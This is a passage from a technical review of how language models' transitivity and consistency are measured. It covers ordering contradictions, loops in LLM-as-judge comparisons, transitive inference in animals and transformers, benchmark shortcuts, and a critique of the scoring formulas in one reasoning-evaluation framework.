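| GPT-o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 82.4 | 59.4 |
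| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 | 75.1 |

Small models did much worse than most of the large ones, but size does not fully explain the scores. Qwen3-235B, a large model, scored only about 75% in both directions on the cities.

These figures do not measure how many loops the models produced. For example, a model that answers "before" to every question fails the swap test on every pair. Each pair then has an arrow in each direction, and any ranking must contradict one of the two. The score is 100%, even though the model may have no problem with transitivity other than its fixed answer.

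More generally, let d be the share of pairs on which the model fails the swap test. Let r be the share on which its two answers agree with each other but go against the ranking. A pair of the first kind adds one backward arrow and a pair of the second kind adds two, so

inconsistency = d + 2r.

Only r reflects cyclic triples that remain after removing order effects. Llama-3-8B's 82.2% could come entirely from failed swap tests. Reporting d separately, and counting cyclic triples only among pairs that pass the swap test, would show whether it does.

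The paper's case studies suggest that order effects contributed to the contradictions. Lin and colleagues found that some models answered "before" more often than "after", and that some analyzed the two items in reverse order but did not reverse the relation in the final answer. Other contradictions arose because a model produced different dates for the same event.

They attribute the poor east–west scores to negative numbers, since American longitudes are negative when measured in degrees east. But a model that always took −91 to be greater than −82 would swap east and west throughout, which is still a consistent order, so it would score 0%. The high scores must therefore come from making this mistake only some of the time, or from a preference for one answer.

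The scores of the weakest models are also rough. Reversing a ranking flips every arrow between forward and backward, so either the ranking or its reverse has at most half of the arrows backward. An exact minimum score therefore cannot exceed 100%. The paper's second approximation, which places the items on a line and gradually shifts them to reduce conflicts, still gave DeepSeek-V2-16B a score of 112% on recent figures. Across models, though, the two approximations agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98.

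Teaching the models the facts did not make their comparisons consistent. After Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the dates and positions, its recall of the works' dates rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency score on the works fell by only 1.2 points. Qwen2-7B became more inconsistent on every set.

In other tasks, the prompt contained all the facts needed, so by the researchers' definition the score measured errors rather than contradictions. GPT-4o scored 0% on an invented map when the prompt gave the coordinates. When the prompt gave only each object's position relative to the next, GPT-4o's east–west score rose to 72.7%, while GPT-o4-mini's stayed at 0%. On a family tree of 11 people described by ten facts, scores ranged from 2.0% for GPT-o4-mini to 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2-16B.

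Newer evidence confirms that a model can rarely contradict itself and still make many errors. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models relate events in stories, using relations such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". A DeepSeek model was nearly consistent but got 24.7% of its answers wrong. Forcing the models' answers to be consistent changed their accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

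### Transitivity in token probabilities

Researchers can also test transitivity without asking the model any questions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCT, a set of tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. One example has three statements: a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and a golden retriever is a mammal. The model assigns a probability to the last word of each. Even a good continuation may have a low probability because many words could fit, so the researchers rescale each probability into an estimate of whether the word is acceptable.

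Let p₁ and p₂ be the rescaled probabilities of the two premises and p₃ that of the conclusion. Treating the three as independent, the probability that the model respects the rule is

1 − p₁p₂(1 − p₃).

The rule fails only if the model accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, which is one of the eight possible combinations of answers. A model that answered by coin flip would therefore satisfy the rule 87.5% of the time, so the researchers count an example as passed only if the model satisfies the rule more often than that.

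Larger models passed less often. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the pass rate fell from 81.0% for the smallest model to 40.4% for the largest tested. It fell from 52.7% to 35.2% for Llama-3 and from 76.4% to 56.4% for Qwen3.

Richardson and colleagues point out that this does not mean larger models reason worse. In a related test with a single premise, models completed the phrase "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of". The smallest Gemma model gave "flea" a rescaled probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, while the largest gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. The largest model had learned more about the species and favored the more specific word, which lowered its score. A model that has learned nothing about the species passes easily, because a rule cannot fail when its premise is rejected.

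The researchers also required the model to support all three statements, instead of only the rule connecting them. With this requirement, the share of examples passed rose slightly with model size for Gemma-3, from 40.8% to 45.1%, hardly changed for Qwen3, and still fell for Llama-3. The decline for Gemma-3 and Qwen3 therefore depends on counting examples as passed even when the model does not accept the premises.

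### Comparisons that need not form an order

A loop is a contradiction only if the relation is transitive, and similarity isn't. For example, if two numbers are similar when the larger is less than twice the smaller, then 10 is similar to 15 and 15 is similar to 22, but 10 is not similar to 22.

If "much larger than" means at least twice as large, it is transitive, but "not much larger than" is not. A tester who ranks the second number above the first whenever the answer is "no" can therefore create a loop from correct answers. For example, 15 is not much larger than 10, so the tester ranks 10 above 15. Similarly, 22 is not much larger than 15, so the tester ranks 15 above 22. But 22 is much larger than 10, so the tester ranks 22 above 10, which completes the loop.

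Even exact mathematical comparisons can form a loop. For example, suppose three fair three-sided dice have the numbers 2, 4 and 9 on die A, 1, 6 and 8 on die B, and 3, 5 and 7 on die C. A rolls higher than B in five of the nine possible outcomes, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine, so a model that reports all three results is correct.

Preferences between essays can form a loop for a similar reason. Suppose three essays rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on clarity; B, C, A on evidence; and C, A, B on style. A judge who prefers whichever essay wins on two of the three criteria prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such loops in language models' benchmark results by taking majorities over measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and describes the loops as widespread. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based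 Document Reranking* (2025) similarly explains loops in search results by noting that a document can be relevant to a query in several valid ways.

Language models may apply several standards too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several underlying orders predict their choices better than one. If a loop comes from stable standards, it should reappear when the tester repeats the questions or swaps the options. A results table in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows that Llama 4's choices in the most severe group of moral violations contained the same loop whichever situation came first. In another group, its choices formed a complete order of seven principles with the situations in one order but contained a loop when they were swapped, which suggests that position affected them.

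### Language models as judges

Developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better, because human graders are slow and expensive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took answers from three models to the same instruction and had a judge compare each pair twice, swapping which answer came first. After averaging the two results, they found loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

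The order in which the two answers appear explains much of this. For more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its preference on at least one pair when the answers were swapped. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some loops on instructions where swapping never changed its preference, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it weighs different qualities in different comparisons. Its rate of loops was highest when all three models being compared were about equally good. This fits their explanation, but it could also be because small errors are more likely to reverse a preference between nearly equal answers.

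Loops matter in practice because many leaderboards compare every model with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking.

An average rate doesn't show how loops are distributed across documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cyclic triple. For one document, 30.4% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic, which is more than random choices would produce on average.

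In the same study, a low rate of cyclic triples did not guarantee good judgments. Only 4.1% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic overall, yet its ranking was almost unrelated to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.07. GPT-4o-mini had 1.4% cyclic triples and a correlation of 0.71. Removing the fewest arrows needed to eliminate cycles before ranking left Mistral-Small's correlation unchanged and lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 0.64.

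Published rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a loop, not the share of triples that are cyclic. If a judge orders seven answers perfectly except for putting the last above the first, all seven belong to a loop and the rate is 100%, while only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. *ELSPR* also treats a preference that changes when the two answers swap positions as a tie, represented by an arrow in each direction. Two ties and one clear preference can then count as a violation, although a judge who cannot see small differences would be right to answer that way.

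*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cycle rate of 44% when eight models judged how engaging six replies to a conversation were. If each pair has only one winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples among six replies (40%) can be cyclic. In some pairs, therefore, each reply must have beaten the other at least once, so the rate includes order effects as well as loops.

The usual remedy is to collect many comparisons and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a strength sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

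1 ÷ (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

The fitted strengths always form a single order, even if the judge's answers do not. Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and ranked them by their fitted strengths. The rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of position but produced more loops. Allowing ties also produced more loops.

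Yu and colleagues instead trained a judge on data without the comparisons that caused loops. The share of answers in loops fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human graders rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

Qian and colleagues combine several judges and estimate each one's reliability while fitting the strengths, without human grades. Judges whose comparisons contained fewer loops received more weight, and on summaries the average correlation with human rankings rose from 49.4% to 50.5%. The method cannot correct a bias that most of the judges share. If they all consistently prefer longer answers, their judgments will contain few loops, and the combined ranking will favor longer answers.

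## Inferring an order from stated comparisons, and the shortcuts that pass

A model can avoid loops without inferring anything. If it knows the lengths of the Nile, the Danube and the Rhine, it can compare each pair separately, and its answers will be consistent because they rely on the same lengths. To test transitive inference, the tester instead states that A is above B and B is above C, then asks about A and C, which no statement compares directly. The answer follows from the statements, so the tester can count correct answers as well as contradictions.

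In the standard version, the items form a single order and each statement, or premise, compares two neighbors. For n items there are n − 1 premises, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs to infer. With seven items, six premises determine the order within the other 15 pairs.

### From Piaget's children to pigeons

The task comes from psychology, where Jean Piaget took success at it as a sign of logical thought. A child who hears that Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol should conclude that Alice is taller than Carol. Piaget expected children to manage this only from about the age of seven (Zentall, 2023, *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*).

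Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, argued that younger children might fail because they forget the premises. They also pointed out that with only three items, a child can answer correctly by remembering Alice as "tall", without using Betty, because Alice is always the taller one and Carol never is. They therefore used five rods, A to E, and drilled children on the four neighboring pairs. The crucial question was which of B and D was longer, because each had been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter rod in another. Children as young as four showed evidence of inferring the answer. Psychologists still dispute this result. Later experimenters have had trouble repeating it at that age, and many children who remember the premises still fail the three-item version.

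Experimenters can give the same test to animals by rewarding them for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Squirrel monkeys, chimpanzees, rats, pigeons, crows, chicks and fish have passed. Because so many species pass, researchers looked for explanations other than logic.

In longer lists, animals are more accurate when the two items they compare are farther apart in the order, a pattern called the symbolic distance effect. This fits a learner that has arranged the items along a mental line and checks which of the two is nearer the top. If animals went through the premises one by one, they should make more errors on pairs that are farther apart, because they would have more premises to get through.

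Other explanations use only rewards. B appeared with A, which always earned a reward, while D appeared with C, which earned one only some of the time. Some of A's greater value may have transferred to B. But pigeons still preferred B when experimenters equalized the rewards for A and C. Zentall nevertheless favors simple reward models, which fit most of the published data. Human adults who learned by trial and error also chose B over D, and their success did not correlate with noticing that the items formed an order.

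Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, found evidence against the reward models. Before teaching monkeys and people a seven-item order, A to G, they trained them on the last pair alone, so that F was rewarded many times. Under those models, this should have made F hard to reject later, but it did not stop the monkeys or people from learning the whole order. The monkeys, which had practiced on many lists, learned to expect new items to rank above F, and people favored F only briefly. Choosing B over D therefore shows that a learner has some way of ordering the items, but researchers need further experiments to find out which.

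### One number for each item

A learner that ranks items by giving each one a single number will give transitive answers. Let r(A) be the number for A, its scalar rank, and suppose the learner puts A above B whenever r(A) > r(B). If r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C) because numbers are ordered, so the learner also puts A above C. It can do this without connecting any premises when it answers and without representing the relation as transitive.

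Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, show that such ranks arise automatically in models that represent a pair by adding separate contributions from its two items. The output for a pair is then

f(A, B) = r(A) − r(B),

and a positive output means that A is above B. Suppose training on seven items pushes the output for each neighboring pair to 1. The smallest ranks that achieve this are 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. For A and C, which never appeared together, the output is 2, and for A and G it is 6. Random noise is less likely to reverse a larger output, which explains the symbolic distance effect.

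Brains seem to do something similar. According to *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, experiments have found many neurons whose firing rate reflects an item's rank. But *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports that artificial networks correctly inferred the order of every pair through different internal solutions, and that human volunteers' behavior was inconsistent with one intuitive class of these solutions.

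A lookup table works in the opposite way. It stores a separate entry for each pair it has seen, so it can learn any set of comparisons, including a loop such as rock-paper-scissors, but it has no entry for a new pair. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyze models that combine the two methods:

f(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + t(A, B),

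where t is the stored entry and is zero for pairs outside the training data. These models infer a simple order correctly unless they rely entirely on stored entries. Not every network does as well. Lippl and colleagues found that networks that reshape their internal representations during training, which helps on many other tasks, were poor at transitive inference.

Ranks can also produce wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Cheng and Lippl studied nine items in order with one exception, in which item 6 beats item 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 then form a loop, which ranks cannot express. Fitting the exception pushes the ranks of earlier items down and those of later items up, and in some settings the model puts item 7 above item 3. Because t is zero for untrained pairs, the model's answers to them, including the wrong ones, still fit one order.

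Cheng and Lippl saw similar behavior in small Llama and Qwen models that they trained on which of two sports teams or poker hands would win. The models inferred the order correctly when it had no exceptions. When it had one, some models were wrong more than half the time on pairs from opposite sides of the loop.

### Why 9.11 can beat 9.9 without a contradiction

Suppose a model reads decimals as if they were software version numbers. Version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, because 11 is more than 9. As decimals, however, 9.9 is the same as 9.90, which is larger than 9.11. For numbers with up to three decimal places, the misreading amounts to giving a.b the rank

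r = 1,000a + b,

so 9.9 gets 9,009 and 9.11 gets 9,011. Since every comparison follows from these ranks, the model never produces a loop, and it names the same number as larger whichever comes first in the question.

The numbers 9.11, 9.2, 9.5 and 9.9 are in increasing order, but the model orders them 9.2, 9.5, 9.9, 9.11. It is wrong on three of the six pairs, yet it passes all six swap tests and has a perfect coefficient of consistency. The misreading causes no errors when both numbers have the same number of decimal places, so a tester who asked only about prices in dollars and cents would find perfect accuracy as well as perfect consistency, even though the model's method is not valid for decimals in general.

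Subtraction can expose the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, because 9.11 − 9.9 would then have to be positive. A model that subtracts correctly gets −0.79, which contradicts its comparison. The check works only if the model reads the decimals properly when it subtracts. If it repeated its mistake, it would subtract 9 from 11, answer 0.2, and pass the check.

Rewriting the numbers also exposes the misreading. Multiplying both by 100 gives 911 and 990, which have no decimal point to misread. Adding a zero turns 9.9 into 9.90, which ranks at 9,090 under the misreading, so the model now puts it above 9.11. That contradicts its earlier answer, because 9.9 and 9.90 are the same number.

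### An order in the weights and an order in the prompt

Whether a network forms ranks depends on how it learns the comparisons. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to compare images of handwritten characters. Each order had seven images, and the training questions compared only neighboring images.

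In one experiment, the order stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It ranked pairs it had not been trained on more accurately than chance at every distance in the order, and did best on pairs that were far apart. In the network's activity, the pairs lay along a line according to which item ranked higher and by how much. Position along this line accounted for about 41% of the variation in that activity.

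In another experiment, every training example used new images in a new order. The prompt listed all six neighboring pairs in both orders with their results, and ended with a question about one of them. The network answered these questions well, but it could not infer untrained pairs unless they included an end item. It had learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy the result. The researchers tested this explanation by switching off parts of the network. One part was essential, although it did little matching. When they kept only that part and one other, accuracy increased with the amount of matching the other part did.

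The network's partial success with end items shows why Bryant and Trabasso avoided them. An end item has only one neighbor, so it is on the same side of every comparison in the prompt. Without connecting any premises, a network can learn that such an item always ranks highest or lowest.

The network learned to infer an order from the prompt when the researchers included pairs that were not neighbors in the training questions, so its failure after training only on neighbors does not show that it was incapable of inference. Geerts and colleagues point out that questions about neighbors give no sign that the relation is transitive, and that the network can answer all of them by copying.

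Geerts and colleagues also trained a network to work out linear formulas from examples of inputs and outputs in the prompt. The network could then infer orders without any training on comparisons, and it showed the symbolic distance effect. It did not have the matching-and-copying components. The researchers suggest that linear problems encourage a network to give each item a rank.

They also tested seven large language models, which had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning. Some of the stated orders contradicted real sizes, for example by making a goldfish larger than a dolphin. Every model except the smallest did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than when told to imagine them on a circle. This fits the idea that ranks help, but the instruction to arrange sizes on a circle is also confusing, so part of the difference may come from the circle instruction making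 results worse.

End items can raise a score considerably. Of the 15 untrained pairs among seven items, nine include an end item. A model that copied the premises, got these nine right and guessed the other six would average 80% on the untrained pairs. It would also seem fairly consistent, because triples with an end item could not form a loop. On average, 3.25 of the 35 triples (9.3%) would form loops, compared with 25% for a model that guessed every comparison. Testers therefore need to report the pairs without end items separately.

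### Up to 1,024 people in a line

Jiang and Zhai gave large language models ordering problems of increasing length. For each problem, their program puts n people in a line and lists the n − 1 comparisons between neighbors in random order. The model must then answer whether one person is in front of another. The lengths double from 4 people to 1,024, with 200 problems at each length and an equal number of "yes" and "no" answers.

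Each problem also has a reworded version with the same line and the same question. The program turns some premises around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them again. Let R, D and U be the shares of problems that a model gets right in both versions, wrong in both, and right in only one. Then

R + D + U = 1,

average accuracy = R + U/2,

agreement = R + D.

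The accuracies on the two versions, a₁ and a₂, only limit R to a range. R can be at most the smaller of the two and at least a₁ + a₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original problems and 68.5% of the reworded ones, so R could be from 46.0% to 68.5%. It was 56.8%, with 32.7% right in only one version and 10.5% wrong in both. With four people, R was 97.0%.

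The table gives accuracy on the original and reworded problems, followed by agreement, all in percent.

| People | GPT-4.1: original, reworded | Agreement | GPT-5: original, reworded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5, 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.5, 92.5 | 90.0 |
| 128 | 94.0, 92.5 | 87.9 | 97.5, 92.0 | 90.5 |
| 512 | 82.0, 74.0 | 71.0 | 89.0, 71.5 | 68.4 |
| 1,024 | 77.5, 68.5 | 67.3 | 76.0, 68.0 | 67.0 |

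GPT-4.1 had only 20 tokens for its reply and GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so the results concern answers given without a chain of thought.

Random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when given the same prompt twice, but 87.9% of the time when the wording changed. Shuffling the premises made little difference to accuracy, but also reversing each one lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5.

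The choice of relation also mattered. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original problems fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when the same lines ran from left to right instead of front to back, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions. A valid ordering method would work equally well for both relations. Models could sometimes handle unfamiliar words, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with the invented relation "more zorbic than". But with two invented words for directions, no model's answers agreed across versions much more than its general lean toward "yes" or "no" would predict, even though the prompt explained how the two words were related.

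Agreement can rise when a model gets worse. Jiang and Zhai switched off four attention heads (small components that move information between words) in Qwen3-8B. Agreement between the original and reworded versions of the problems rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original problems and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the reworded ones.

### What written reasoning adds

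Reasoning before answering makes a large difference. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort and added a separate set of problems with 2,048 people. The table shows percentages, and its last three columns are calculated from the accuracy and agreement they report for the 2,048-person problems.

| Effort | Up to 1,024 people: original, reworded | 2,048 people: original, reworded | Both right | Both wrong | One right |
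|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1, 82.6 | 67.0, 67.5 | 47.5 | 13.0 | 39.5 |
| Low | 97.7, 96.9 | 64.5, 53.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Medium | 99.4, 98.8 | 85.0, 61.5 | 57.5 | 11.0 | 31.5 |
| High | 99.9, 99.4 | 94.0, 65.0 | 63.0 | 4.0 | 33.0 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes on lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it solved 94.0% of the original problems but 65.0% of the reworded ones. At this length, low effort gave the highest agreement between the two versions, 82.5%, but the lowest average accuracy, because the model often got both versions wrong.

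Length may not be the only reason for the drop at 2,048. For the shorter lines in this comparison, the program turned around a block of premises at the back of the line, but for 2,048 people it turned around about half of the premises, scattered along the whole line. Scattering alone can make the problems harder. On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 82.6% on reworded problems with a block of changes and 74.9% on those with scattered changes. The original problems were not reworded, so the fall from 99.9% to 94.0% at high effort is better evidence that length matters.

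More reasoning sometimes makes a model less accurate. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to classify logical statements as true or false, some by writing a proof first and others by answering directly. They then tested both kinds on statements that needed longer proofs than those in training. Writing a proof generally helped with varied statements that had fairly short proofs. With more uniform statements that needed long proofs, it lowered accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points, and many of the models' proofs never finished. These models had learned from fixed example proofs, whereas many current models develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the result does not conflict with GPT-5.4's gains.

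Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small transformer trained on B separate chains of D symbols. The task was to determine whether one symbol leads to another. As the number of chains grew, the network's accuracy on distances not used in training fell in proportion to 1/B² when it answered directly but stayed high when it listed a whole chain first. Answering directly worked better with longer chains. Doubling the network's width doubled the chain length it could learn when it answered directly but multiplied it by only about 1.4 when it listed the chain.

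In this task, the two symbols came from different chains whenever the correct answer was "no". A network could therefore answer every question by recognizing whether both symbols belonged to the same chain, without knowing their order. Tong and colleagues left reversed pairs from a single chain for later work.

### The two ends of the line

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their problems also have a shortcut. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. The person at the front appears in only one premise, which places them in front of someone. A model that finds this premise can answer without reading the others. A line of 1,024 people then needs no more inference than a line of three, although the premise is harder to find in a longer text. Jiang and Zhai therefore do not interpret the falling scores as a limit on multistep inference.

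A sample prompt in their paper shows how the shortcut can bypass the chain. It describes eight people and asks whether Heather is in front of Michelle. The only premise about Heather puts her in front of Charles, so the shortcut gives "yes", presumably the intended answer. But Charles is in front of Mark, and Donna is in front of both Mark and the people in the chain that leads to Michelle, so the premises do not determine whether Heather is in front of Michelle. The chain would be complete if Mark were in front of Donna, so the program or the paper seems to have reversed that premise.

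The slip is probably isolated. If turning a premise around regularly reversed its meaning, turning them all around would reverse the whole line, and a model that read them correctly would get nearly every answer wrong. But GPT-4.1 scored 84.1% with all the premises turned around.

An earlier version of the program allowed another shortcut because it listed everyone's names in the order of the line before stating the premises. After training on such prompts, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% on both the original and the reworded problems at every length up to 2,048. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, it scored 62.3% on the original problems and 66.1% on the reworded ones, only slightly better than before training. Rewording the premises could not expose this shortcut while the names stayed in order.

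A tester can block the shortcut at the ends by asking about two people inside the line who are not neighbors, such as the third and sixth of eight. Each of them is in front of someone in one premise and behind someone in another, so no single premise settles the question. A line of n people has (n − 3)(n − 4)/2 such pairs, which gives one pair for five people (B and D in Bryant and Trabasso) and 520,710 for 1,024 people.

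Even then, a model could follow a few premises from one person to the front of the line and guess that this person is ahead of the other. The guess would usually be right if the other person were chosen at random. Pairs near the middle of a long line are harder to guess this way, so testers should report results by position as well as by distance.

Jiang and Zhai describe a second task that blocks a similar shortcut. The program generates rules about invented words, such as "if a and b, then c", and the model must decide whether a given conclusion follows. When the answer is "no", the program breaks the derivation somewhere but still includes a rule that ends in the conclusion, so finding that rule is not enough to show that the conclusion follows.

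With four rules, GPT-4.1 solved both versions of 90.0% of these problems. With 32 rules, all eight models tested were within four points of chance on the original wording. GPT-4.1 had scored 99.5% on lines of 32 people. This contrast suggests that the shortcut at the ends accounts for much of the success on the lines, but does not prove it, because the rules are also harder to combine than comparisons.

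## Scoring the reasoning text instead of the answers: a worked examination of one framework

The tests so far compare a model's answers. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead score the text that a model writes before its answer. Their framework measures forward-backward consistency, transitivity, sensitivity to changed numbers, and robustness to changed wording. They applied it to Qwen3-0.6B, one of Alibaba's smallest models, and concluded that the model relies more on pattern matching than on computation.

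Their case for looking past accuracy begins with a company whose revenue starts at $200 million and grows by 15% a year for three years. The correct answer is about $304 million (200 × 1.15³). They suggest that a model could also reach this answer by adding 15% three times and rounding the total to 50%. But that shortcut gives $300 million, or $290 million without the rounding, so checking the exact figure would already catch the error. The reflected-point problem supports their case better, because undoing two rounds instead of six gave exactly the right answer.

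The abstract reports accuracy above 70%, backward consistency of 15% and transitivity of 32.2%. The paper averages the last two figures to give the model an overall reasoning ability of 23.6%. The formulas behind these percentages don't measure what their names suggest, so the results don't show that the model is usually right without being able to reason.

### Questions about dates, and 1.1% accuracy

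The test questions measure how well models handle time, not mathematics. They come from a set of 2,853 that Wei, Su and colleagues introduced in *MenatQA* (2023). In one example, a passage lists events at Twitter, and the model has to say who was chief executive from May 2013 to 2020. The expected answer is Jack Dorsey, although Dick Costolo held the post until 2015. Other questions shuffle the sentences of the passage or add a hypothetical date. The answer is always a phrase from the passage or "unanswerable", so a model has to compare dates but do almost no calculation.

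*Catch Me If You Can* reports in a table of robustness results that 1.1% of answers were exactly correct on the original questions and between 0.9% and 1.3% on altered ones. The paper does not explain where "70%+" comes from. The closest figures are the robustness scores, 0.73 to 0.74, which do not measure accuracy. Accuracy above 70% would also be surprising for such a small model. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, the best exact-match score on any type of question without special prompts or tools was 53.4%, from a model more than 20 times as large.

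A reply such as "It was Jack Dorsey" would fail exact match, so the true accuracy may be well above 1.1%. But if it is close to 1.1%, the other scores can't show that the model's high accuracy is misleading, because its accuracy isn't high.

The table also gives a strict reasoning match for 41.6% of the questions, which is hard to believe. By the paper's formula, a strict match requires every step to be identical to the reference solution, and a model that achieved this so often would get far more than 1.1% of the answers right. The figure probably comes from a looser comparison.

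Sahoo and colleagues also report that reasoning gets worse as questions require more steps, but they estimate the number of steps from the question's wording rather than from how someone would solve it. One formula starts at one step and adds another if the question mentions a period of time. A second formula also adds a third of a step for each capitalized word, up to one step. The Twitter question therefore counts as two steps under the first formula and three under the second.

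### Consistency as shared words

To measure forward-backward consistency, the researchers have the model reason from the question to the answer and then from the answer back to the question. The score is the Jaccard similarity of the two texts:

consistency = (distinct words that appear in both texts) ÷ (distinct words that appear in either text).

The 15% is the average of this ratio. It does not mean that the model worked backward successfully on 15% of the questions, since the formula does not measure whether either text is correct.

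The forward text "Multiply 17 by 24. The product is 408." has eight distinct words, including the numbers. A correct backward text is "Split 408 into groups of 24. There are 17 groups." It has nine distinct words and shares only 17, 24 and 408 with the forward text. The two texts have 14 distinct words between them, so the score is 3 ÷ 14, or 21%. A false backward text is "Multiply 408 by 24. The product is 17." It scores 100% because it uses the same eight words as the forward text.

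Correct reasoning in the two directions should often use different words, because division replaces multiplication and the unknown becomes a known quantity. The score is also limited by the difference in length, since the backward texts averaged about 7.7 steps and the forward ones about 6.4. If the number of distinct words grew in proportion to the number of steps, the score could not exceed 83%, even if the backward text contained every word of the forward one.

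The realistic comparison for 15% is about 33%, not 100%. In the paper's own results, when the model reasoned forward about both an original question and a reworded version, the overlap between its two texts was 0.337. For the other alterations, such as shuffled words or added distractions, it was between 0.327 and 0.337. If two texts have equally many distinct words, a score of 33% means they share half of them, and 15% means they share about a quarter.

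A baseline from unrelated texts would also help, but Sahoo and colleagues give none. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports one for solutions to advanced problems. The median overlap was 0.22 for random pairs and 0.48 for pairs of solutions to the same problem when the model's success was stable across versions. These figures show that zero is the wrong reference point, though they do not transfer directly to shorter texts about dates.

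In the same study, when the researchers renamed the variables in a problem, solutions had more word overlap with the model's original solution in stable cases than in brittle ones, by an average of 0.75 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.23 when they compared the solutions with an expert's instead. A drop in overlap may therefore be a useful warning that a model has changed its approach, but the new approach may be just as valid.

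Comparing the structure of two texts instead of their words does not remove this problem. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a model finding the original pressure of a compressed gas, once in Hindi and once in Russian. Both solutions are correct, but their structural similarity is only 0.269, because one states some of the data within its formula steps, while the other lists the data, the unit conversion and the rounding separately.

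MenatQA poses a further difficulty because one answer can fit many questions. A model that starts from "Jack Dorsey", for example, cannot identify the question to reconstruct. A backward problem is valid only if the answer determines the missing part, as it does when the missing part is a suitably chosen number.

### A transitivity score that favors contradictions

For the transitivity score, a program reduces each step of the reasoning to a subject, a relation and an object. "A is larger than B" becomes a link from A to B. If step i has the object oᵢ and step j has the subject sⱼ, the basic score for T steps is

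(number of pairs i < j with oᵢ = sⱼ) ÷ (T(T − 1)/2).

This is the share of all pairs of steps in which the later step starts where the earlier one ended. In a flawless linear chain, such as A to B, B to C, C to D, each step connects only to the next. That makes T − 1 connections, so the score is

(T − 1) ÷ (T(T − 1)/2) = 2 ÷ T.

The framework divides by the number of pairs to make chains of different lengths comparable, but this makes them less comparable. A flawless chain scores 67% with three steps, about 31% with 6.4 steps (the model's average), and 20% with ten.

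The reported 32.2% comes from an adjusted score, which averages the basic score with a second term. That term adds 0.1 for every pair of steps that mention a common item, up to a maximum of 1. A flawless chain of 6.4 steps has 5.4 such pairs, so it scores (0.31 + 0.54) ÷ 2, or about 43%. The second term favors longer texts because it counts pairs instead of measuring the proportion of pairs that share an item.

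The table applies both versions to four short arguments.

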